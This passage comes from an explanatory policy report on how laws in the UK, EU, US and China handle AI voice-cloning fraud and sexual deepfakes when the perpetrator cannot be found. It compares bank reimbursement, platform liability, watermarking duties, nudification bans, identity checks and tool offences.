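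Until the regulation applies, victims in the EU depend mostly on older rules for unauthorised payments. In Ireland, APP fraud caused €74.8 million in losses and made up over 45% of payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. More than one in ten people there reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, compared with 3.9% in 2019 (The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026)).

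### American platforms and Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars most claims that treat an online service as the publisher of something a user posted. Exceptions include federal crimes and intellectual property.

An early case shows how this affects a victim who cannot find the perpetrator. In 1995 an unknown person used AOL to advertise T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number in the advertisements. Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, received death threats. He told AOL, but more advertisements appeared. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though he had warned it. The judges feared that services would otherwise delete anything that drew a complaint.

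Victims of scam advertisements have found some ways around the immunity that do not require them to find the advertisers first. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), an appeals court barred people who had lost money through Facebook advertisements from suing Meta for negligence, but let them argue that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against such advertisements. The same year, a judge let the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest continue a suit against Meta over fake investment advertisements that used his image, because Meta's advertising tools might have helped to create them.

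Reuters reported in November 2025 that internal Meta documents projected about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. But if it is even partly right, Meta is the kind of gatekeeper Kraakman had in mind, one with too little reason of its own to stop the fraud.

Full liability could have side effects. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) examines how stricter rules can change a platform's prices, terms and investments as well as the amount of misconduct. A platform that had to repay every victim might verify its advertisers, but it might also turn away small businesses that cost more to check than they spend on ads. A duty that begins only once the platform has been warned, as in the EU's rules, costs less to meet but does not help people defrauded before the warning.

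### Removing an image without finding its maker

The Take It Down Act, a US law of May 2025, deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, signs the request, identifies the image and states that it was published without their consent. The person making the request doesn't have to know who made the image or which model was used, so the law works equally well for images from hosted and downloaded models. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise a platform that fails to comply.

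The duty covers only intimate images, so it would not help Forrest with the fake investment advertisements. A woman whose picture is on ten sites has to contact all ten, and a site abroad may ignore her. Critics also worry about false requests. The law protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith and gives the person who posted it no formal way to object, so a cautious platform has an incentive to delete a picture before checking whether the request is valid.

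Removal does not compensate the woman or punish anyone. The act also makes it a crime to publish such images, with up to two years in prison when they show an adult, but prosecutors can't charge anyone until they know who published them.

| Aim | Who has to be found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repay the victim | Her bank | The British reimbursement rules |
| Take down the content | The site that shows it | The Take It Down Act's 48-hour duty |
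| Punish the wrongdoer | The person who committed the crime | The Take It Down Act's criminal offence |

These aims can conflict. If a platform deletes an image together with the records of the account that posted it, the police lose their best lead. A platform can avoid this by hiding the image from the public and keeping the account records for investigators.

### Careless customers and blocked payments

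A common objection to refunds is that people will be less careful if someone else pays for their mistakes. British banks have rejected only 3% of claims because the customer took too little care, and 0.5% of claims by value because the customer was lying. These figures are some evidence against the objection, but they aren't conclusive. Banks told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove, and some suspect more false claims than they can show. Also, only 24% of consumers knew the refund rules existed in January 2025. The rules can't make people less careful if they don't know about them, so any effect will be easier to judge once more people do.

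Banks may also block genuine payments to avoid paying for fraudulent ones. After the rules began, about £116 of every £1 million that people sent through Faster Payments went to APP fraud. Suppose a new check catches half of that fraud and wrongly stops 0.1% of genuine payments by value. For every £1 million sent, it would stop £58 of fraud and about £1,000 of genuine payments, about 17 times as much. Most of the genuine payments would go through after a phone call, but someone buying a house may not be able to wait.

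Frontier Economics found more delays, mainly for payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges and for customers whom banks considered vulnerable or suspected of moving stolen money. Overall use of Faster Payments kept growing, but the rules could still seriously harm a small group, such as people who lose their accounts because a bank wrongly suspects them. Nobody has measured that harm. Before the rules began, the regulator had estimated that delays and extra checks would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year.

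### Higher costs and fraud that moves elsewhere

The banks' total refunds did not change, because they repaid a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud. They spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. For most firms, refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but one firm's rose by 2.6%. Smaller firms may find the cost harder to absorb.

The evaluation did not establish how much of the cost customers pay through higher prices. If banks passed on all of the £249.6 million they refunded in the year to March 2026, it would cost less than £5 per British adult. As with any insurance, careful customers would help cover losses caused by others' carelessness, but one family would no longer have to bear a loss of £8,000 alone.

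Some fraud seems to have moved to payments that the rules do not cover. After several stable years, losses on payments abroad from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but that increase began in 2023 and partly reflects the general growth of cryptocurrency. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator says that criminals are adapting.

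This displacement could cancel the benefit. After the banks' extra costs, the £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for slow frauds that victims have not yet reported, and subtracts £39 million on the assumption that the rules caused the whole rise in payments abroad. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects a net benefit because fraud would probably have grown without the rules. That is plausible, but the size of the benefit depends on how much fraud would have grown, which nobody could observe.

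### Pressure on perpetrators and developers

A victim who has her money back has less reason to pursue the fraudster. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) accepts that the reimbursement rules have helped victims but argues that they are not stopping the fraud. But few victims could pursue a fraudster before the rules existed. Under the British rules, a bank can ask the customer to agree to a police report, and can refuse a refund if she is grossly negligent about it. The bank may also investigate better than she can. If it handles hundreds of claims, it can notice that several customers paid the same account, and it can afford court orders that would cost her more than she lost.

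The British rules put no financial pressure on the developer of the AI tool. A voice-cloning website that doesn't check for consent pays nothing, however many refunds the banks make. Lawmakers could let banks recover part of the money from such a website, much as the EU plans to let them recover it from platforms. A bank that had repaid 300 customers deceived by voices cloned on the same website would have a claim large enough to be worth bringing, but it would still have to show which website cloned the voices.

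## AI laws that address a known provider or deployer

A British bank owes its customer a refund whoever deceived her. Laws written specifically for AI mostly work differently, because they give duties to the company that supplies a system or the person who uses it. What such a duty achieves when the user is missing depends partly on how he got the tool. Three versions of the call to Lyon can test this:

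1. The caller used a voice-cloning website run by a company with a real name and address.
2. He ran an open-weight speech model on his own laptop.
3. He bought a tool on Telegram from a hidden seller like KT, whose software passed his requests to another company's hosted model.

### Marking and labelling under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a generative AI system to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Article 50(4) requires the deployer to tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. One duty can apply without the other. The European Commission's 2026 guidelines give the example of a personal Christmas card with deepfakes on it, which the tool's provider has to mark but the family that made the card doesn't have to label.

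The labelling duty is almost useless against fraud. To comply, the Lyon caller would have had to tell the mother that her son's voice was fake. The authorities could fine him for not doing so only after finding him, and by then they could charge him with fraud. His boss might not even face the fine. The Commission says that a client who leaves decisions about AI to an advertising agency is not a deployer. By the same logic, a gang leader who ordered the fraud but let the caller choose the tools might not be a deployer.

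The marking duty is more useful because, in the first version of the case, it applies to a company that a regulator can find. If the website marked its audio and the mark survived the phone line, the police could trace a recording of the call to the website.

In the second version, the result depends on what the laboratory released. The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50, so whoever releases a complete open-source voice-cloning program must make it mark its output. A laboratory that releases only a model, which someone else must build into a working system, has no such duty, though the Commission encourages it to add marks. If the caller, whom nobody can find, builds the system for his own use, he might count as its provider as well as its deployer and would then have a second duty.

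The hidden seller in the third version becomes a provider by offering the tool under its own name, but a regulator that looked for KT's supposed company would find nobody to fine. If the developer of the hosted model offers its system in the EU, it must still mark that system's output. The seller's software can strip the metadata before passing the file on, though a watermark in the sound might survive.

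One part of the guidelines comes close to requiring a deployer's name. Article 50(1) covers AI systems that talk directly to people, and the Commission says AI agents should disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. An honest company's booking agent would then name the company, but a fraudster could give the agent a false name to disclose. The rule also probably doesn't apply when a person types the words for a cloned voice to speak, because the person is then conducting the conversation.

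### What the Code of Practice asks of open-weight developers

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in final form on 10 June, sets out how companies can meet these duties. For images, audio and video, providers who sign it generally promise to add both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. Signatories must also offer a free tool for checking files, which the police can use without limit.

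Earlier drafts set stricter expectations for developers who release weights. The first draft suggested that they encode marks in the weights of open-weight models during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) describes the change from firm obligations on model developers to encouragement, and notes that Article 50 itself covers only systems.

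| What the developer releases | Must it mark output under Article 50(2)? | What the final Code expects from a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted service | Yes | Two kinds of mark, a free detector, and terms that forbid users to remove metadata marks |
| A complete open-source program | Yes | The same marks and detector, but only a note asking users not to remove the marks |
| Model weights alone | No | Encouragement to build in a watermark and supply a detector |

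A developer of model weights can also sign the Code voluntarily, and the Code's commitments then apply to the model as far as they fit.

The Code also excuses signatories from keeping a signing key secret where running the program on a user's own computer makes secrecy impossible. Such a program needs a private key to sign its metadata, and a skilled user could extract that key. Anyone who does so can sign false records in the developer's name, so a valid signature from such a program is much weaker evidence than one from a hosted service.

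The drafters' decision to drop the firm duty on weights is understandable. Further training badly weakened most of the text watermarks researchers had put into a model's parameters, so the duty would have required something developers could not reliably deliver. But image watermarks have survived casual changes better, and a firm duty limited to images might have caught some careless users.

Even full compliance might not help the police much. The Code encourages signatories to record the name of the system, the company and the time in the metadata, so an investigator would know whom to ask. But logging is optional, and the Code explicitly excludes any general commitment to keep prompts or records of what users do. Signatories that do log outputs must let users control what is stored and for how long. Read literally, this would let a fraudster limit the log of his own fakes, although the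 company might still have his account and payment details.

### Who signed the Code

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, according to a European Commission list (2026). The providers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which all release downloadable models, also signed, as did the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai.

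ElevenLabs, whose service produced the fake Biden message, is not on the list. xAI, Stability AI, the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the hosting sites Hugging Face and Civitai are also absent. Companies can legally decline to sign, and ElevenLabs could still mark everything it produces. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that providers who don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and may receive more requests for information.

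The list is therefore a poor guide to which tools mark their output, especially among tools used by fraudsters, because a company that hides its address has no reason to sign anything.

### The ban on nudification tools

The EU's newest rule bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. The Commission's original proposal to amend the AI Act did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

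On the same day, the four-month grace period for marking output ended for generative systems that were on the market before August. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking the ban, and €15 million or 3% for failing to mark output, whichever is higher in each case.

The text the European Union adopted bans a provider from offering a system intended to make such material. It also bans a provider from offering a system in which such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result, obtainable "without requiring significant technical modification", unless the provider takes reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

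Lawmakers deliberately focused on providers. Euronews (2026) quotes the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky saying "we cannot enforce human behaviour here", so they were acting against the technology. This approach works well for a hosted tool like Grok, which xAI can correct for everyone at once. Because Grok is built into X, a very large platform, the Commission's AI Office can police it directly, whereas in the British case Ofcom had found that xAI was outside its jurisdiction.

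Open image models are harder to judge. The recitals list possible safeguards, but most of them, such as prompt filters and abuse detection, need someone to operate them. Once a model has been downloaded, the only safeguards that are hard to remove are those built into the weights, such as by cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse. In 2022, Stability AI filtered nude pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many users disliked the results, and the company loosened the filter in the next version.

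Much depends on what counts as a significant technical modification, which no court has decided. Deleting one line of code to switch off a filter surely doesn't count, so a developer that relies on such a filter may be breaking the law. Training a LoRA on photographs of a colleague may well count, even though it is quick and easy.

In April 2026, before the text was final, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that open-source providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final recitals partly reflect this position by making allowance for open-source releases.

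The ban may also miss the people who adapt open models. Under the AI Act, placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The users who adapted the model of the schoolteacher may have done it as a hobby. A hidden company selling one-click nude images is clearly covered, but regulators cannot enforce a fine of 7% of its turnover if they don't know who owns it.

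The person who makes the image may also fall outside the ban. Euronews reports that the ban affects users who are caught, but the text covers deployers, a term that excludes people using AI privately. The Commission's view that a crime is never purely private would bring some of these users under the ban. However, the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes only when the maker then makes them accessible to the public. In a country with no stricter law, a man who makes such a picture of a neighbour and keeps it to himself might not be a deployer.

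Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, says the further requirement of an identifiable person sets a much higher threshold for protecting victims.

Even against known companies, the ban needs national authorities to enforce it. Only eight member states had named theirs by the time the Parliament voted in June, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*. In late November, 81 MEPs warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework to enforce it (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)).

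### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment set it to take effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The California law covers anyone who makes a generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The provider must embed a hidden disclosure in the system's images, video and audio, giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. It must also offer a free detection tool.

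If the provider records which account received each identifier, the police could use the identifier to trace a file to an account without searching by content. But the act doesn't require providers to keep that record. To protect privacy, it also bars the public detection tool from revealing personal information found in a file, so a victim would still need the police or a court order to learn more.

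The act deals with resale more directly than the EU's rules do. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company, by contract, to keep the disclosures working. If the provider learns that the company has disabled them, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. In the third version of the Lyon case, this could cut the hidden seller off from the hosted model if someone noticed, but it would not identify the caller. Revoking the licence for a downloaded model would do even less, because the file would keep working.

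The threshold of a million users exempts many small services. A voice-cloning site with 20,000 subscribers can cause a great deal of harm and have no obligations under the act, while the provider of a popular photo editor must mark every picture that its AI alters, even harmless holiday photos.

### China's labels and real names

China requires much more information about users. Since January 2023, companies that offer deepfake and voice-generation services to the public have had to verify each user's identity, for example through a mobile number or identity card. Services that edit faces or voices must also remind users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited.

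Since September 2025, AI services have also had to add both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in the metadata. The hidden label identifies the service and gives the content a number. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the service must then tell the user that they have to label it themselves, and must keep a log for at least six months of who received it. Platforms check uploads for hidden labels. If they find none but detect other signs of AI, they have to tell viewers that the content is suspected to be synthetic.

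These rules come closer than any others discussed here to identifying the caller when they are applied to a hosted website. The police could trace the content number to an account and the account to a verified identity, but that identity might be rented rather than the caller's own. The makers of Haotian AI, a Chinese-language product, sold to fraudsters anyway.

When someone runs a model on a home computer, no service checks their identity. A platform's check can flag uploads, but phone calls and private video calls never go through one.

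Linking each synthetic video to a verified person severely harms privacy. A state that can use these links to find a fraudster can also use them to find the author of a video mocking an official. In a country where such a video can lead to prison, many people will reasonably decide not to make it.

### Incident reports in California and New York

A regulator might learn about misuse from developers' reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours.

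In SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from a single incident. Ordinary fraud falls far below that threshold, including the €8,000 taken from the mother and the €95 million that Fideuram sent abroad.

The theft from Binance was large enough to qualify, but the incident must also involve a frontier model in one of a few listed ways, such as a model committing theft without meaningful human oversight. But people seem to have planned the Binance theft for months.

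The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The developer of a hosted model may see signs of it in its logs, but the developer of a downloaded model may learn of it only from the news. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the state to set up a way for the public to report incidents too. If the harm was large enough, a bank or a police force could report it without knowing who the deployer was.

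### The duties compared

| Duty | Who owes it | Hosted website | Model run at home | Hidden reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking, Article 50(2) | Provider | The company, which regulators can fine | Whoever released a complete program; nobody upstream for bare weights | The seller, whom nobody can find |
| Labelling, Article 50(4) | Deployer | The missing caller | The missing caller | The missing caller |
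| Nudification ban, if the harm were a sexual image | Provider and deployer | The company must block and correct misuse | The developer, if misuse needs no significant modification | The seller, whom nobody can find |
| California's hidden disclosures | Provider with over a million monthly users | Only a large company | Only the maker of a very popular system | A large upstream provider, which can end the seller's licence |
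| China's identity checks | AI service | A verified name, possibly a stranger's | Nobody | The seller, which ignores them |
| SB 53 and RAISE reports | Large frontier developer | No report, because the loss is too small | No report | No report |

Most of the useful entries are in the hosted website column. The companies they cover would probably answer a police request without any special AI law, so the law mainly adds better evidence, such as a mark the police can use to identify which company to ask.

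### Whether marking makes unmarked content suspect

Most people who make synthetic media do so lawfully, and these rules were written for them as well as for criminals. Viewers have an interest in knowing that an advertisement shows an invented customer or that a politician never gave a speech. The European Commission says Article 50 is meant to protect trust and informed choice as well as reduce fraud. A rule that 95% of users follow can serve the first two aims even if the other 5% include every fraudster. Some careless offenders will also be caught through the marks.

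Supporters sometimes add that once lawful AI content is marked, people will have more reason to suspect unmarked content. Suppose there are 1,000 voice recordings online, of which 800 are genuine, 190 are lawful AI recordings and 10 are AI frauds. If a marking law leads to marks on 90% of the lawful AI recordings and none of the frauds, 829 recordings will be unmarked, including 800 genuine ones, 19 lawful AI ones and the 10 frauds.

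| | Before marking | Unmarked recordings after marking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a recording is AI-generated | 200 in 1,000 (20%) | 29 in 829 (3.5%) |
| Chance that it is a fraud | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) | 10 in 829 (1.2%) |
| Chance that it is a fraud, if we know it is AI-generated | 10 in 200 (5%) | 10 in 29 (34%) |

An unmarked recording is now much less likely than before to be AI-generated, and only slightly more likely to be fraudulent. A listener who reasons correctly should therefore become more confident that an unmarked voice is real, which is what a fraudster wants. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found a similar effect with news. When they attached warnings to some false headlines, readers found the false headlines without warnings more believable.

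The supporters' argument works once someone knows that a recording is synthetic. A missing mark then raises the chance of fraud from 5% to 34%, because most lawful users would have left the mark in place. This could help a bank or a detective decide which files to check first. But they would need another way to recognise synthetic speech, and the mother in Lyon could rely only on her hearing.

### Duties on model-hosting sites

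Some rules apply to parties other than the provider and deployer. From 1 January 2027, California will bar sites that offer generative AI systems for download from knowingly offering any that don't add the hidden disclosures state law requires. The EU has no equivalent rule aimed at models. Under its Digital Services Act, a hosting site can become liable for illegal content if it knows about it and leaves it up, but the site has no general duty to look for it.

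Hosting sites are worth regulating because a few of them handle so many downloads. A site can remove a model without knowing who trained it or who might misuse it. It can also keep download records for investigators.

The word "knowingly" gives a site an easy defence, since it can avoid testing what its users upload. Users can also move banned models to another site. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, and 404 Media soon found that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed them too, people could still share the files directly with one another.

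Strict enforcement would hurt researchers. A site with hundreds of thousands of models can't examine each one, so the safest policy might be to delete every image or speech model without a built-in mark. Scientists would lose old models they need to repeat earlier experiments, and models they use to train detectors. An exception for verified researchers would help those at universities more than independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

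### Identity checks by cloud companies

Someone without a powerful computer can rent one from a cloud company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Two years later the proposal had not become a final rule.

The check would provide the customer's name even when the customer runs an open-weight model that keeps no logs. It would do little about voice cloning or sexual deepfakes, because people can make both at home with a gaming graphics card. Organised criminals could also avoid the check by using stolen accounts, as the group that took Microsoft customers' access keys did, or by renting from a reseller abroad.

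To find out which customers are foreign, a cloud company has to check all of them. It would then hold identity documents for many people who only wanted to host a website. A student in Kenya might also lose access because the company finds her documents hard to verify. These burdens are easier to justify for someone renting thousands of chips than for someone renting one for an afternoon, so it makes more sense to require checks only above a high threshold of computing power. But almost all the computing a fraudster needs would fall below that threshold.

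### Making it a crime to have the tool

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, which the House of Commons passed in June 2025, would make it an offence to create, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Police who find such a tool on a suspect's computer may be unable to prove that it made any particular image, and under the bill they would not need to.

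Such an offence suits models trained to reproduce known victims, because those models have no lawful purpose. The police still have to find the computer that holds the model. An offender can encrypt the files, or use only prompts with a general model that nobody designed for abuse.

Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to possess any article, including a computer program, for use in fraud. Supplying one for that use carries up to ten years in prison. The prosecution has to prove what the person meant to do with the program, which makes convictions harder to get but protects lawful users. A flat ban on possessing voice-cloning software, by contrast, would criminalise patients and audiobook producers who use it.

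Tool offences can also deter people from testing models for safety. Someone checking whether a new image model can produce abuse images might commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers do this legally. Independent researchers without authorisation would still risk committing a crime.

### Sanctions on sellers

A government can also try to cut sellers off from money. In May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Funnull, a company in the Philippines that supplied internet addresses and other services to fraudulent investment websites. The Treasury linked those websites to more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims. Sanctions freeze a target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the target. Many foreign banks and exchanges also refuse sanctioned customers.

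The Treasury didn't have to find the people who ran the websites or prove anything to a jury. It can also list cryptocurrency addresses, which is useful against a seller like Haotian AI, whose owners are hard to identify. The seller can change its name and open new wallets, but it loses some customers each time, and a business that provides technical support for months can't disappear as easily as a single fraudster.

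Sanctioning the software itself is much more troubling. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. Some of its code ran automatically, and nobody could alter or stop it. Users with lawful reasons for privacy sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court held that this code was not property that the Treasury could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later. The developer of a downloadable speech model likewise can't stop people using it, and a ban on dealing with the model would affect researchers much more than anonymous criminals.

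### Limits on release

A developer or government can prevent misuse of a model's weights by keeping them private. In March 2024, OpenAI announced a model that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech, but gave only a small group of partners access because of the risk of misuse. By then, Coqui, a small company, had released a downloadable model that needed about six seconds.

No major government requires a licence to publish a voice-cloning model. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the weights yet. The EU's nudification ban is a partial exception, because it can prohibit offering an image system without adequate safeguards, even for free.

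Restrictions would work best for an ability that only a few laboratories have. They could then delay its spread, though perhaps only by the few months that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The delay would give banks and phone companies some time to prepare, but it would also keep outside researchers from examining the model in those months, when they might have found its flaws.

Voice cloning has already spread too far for laws that address a known provider or deployer to control it. Microsoft released the speech model VibeVoice in August 2025, then removed its code within weeks after finding that people had used it in ways the company had not intended. Other users had already copied the code and kept sharing it.
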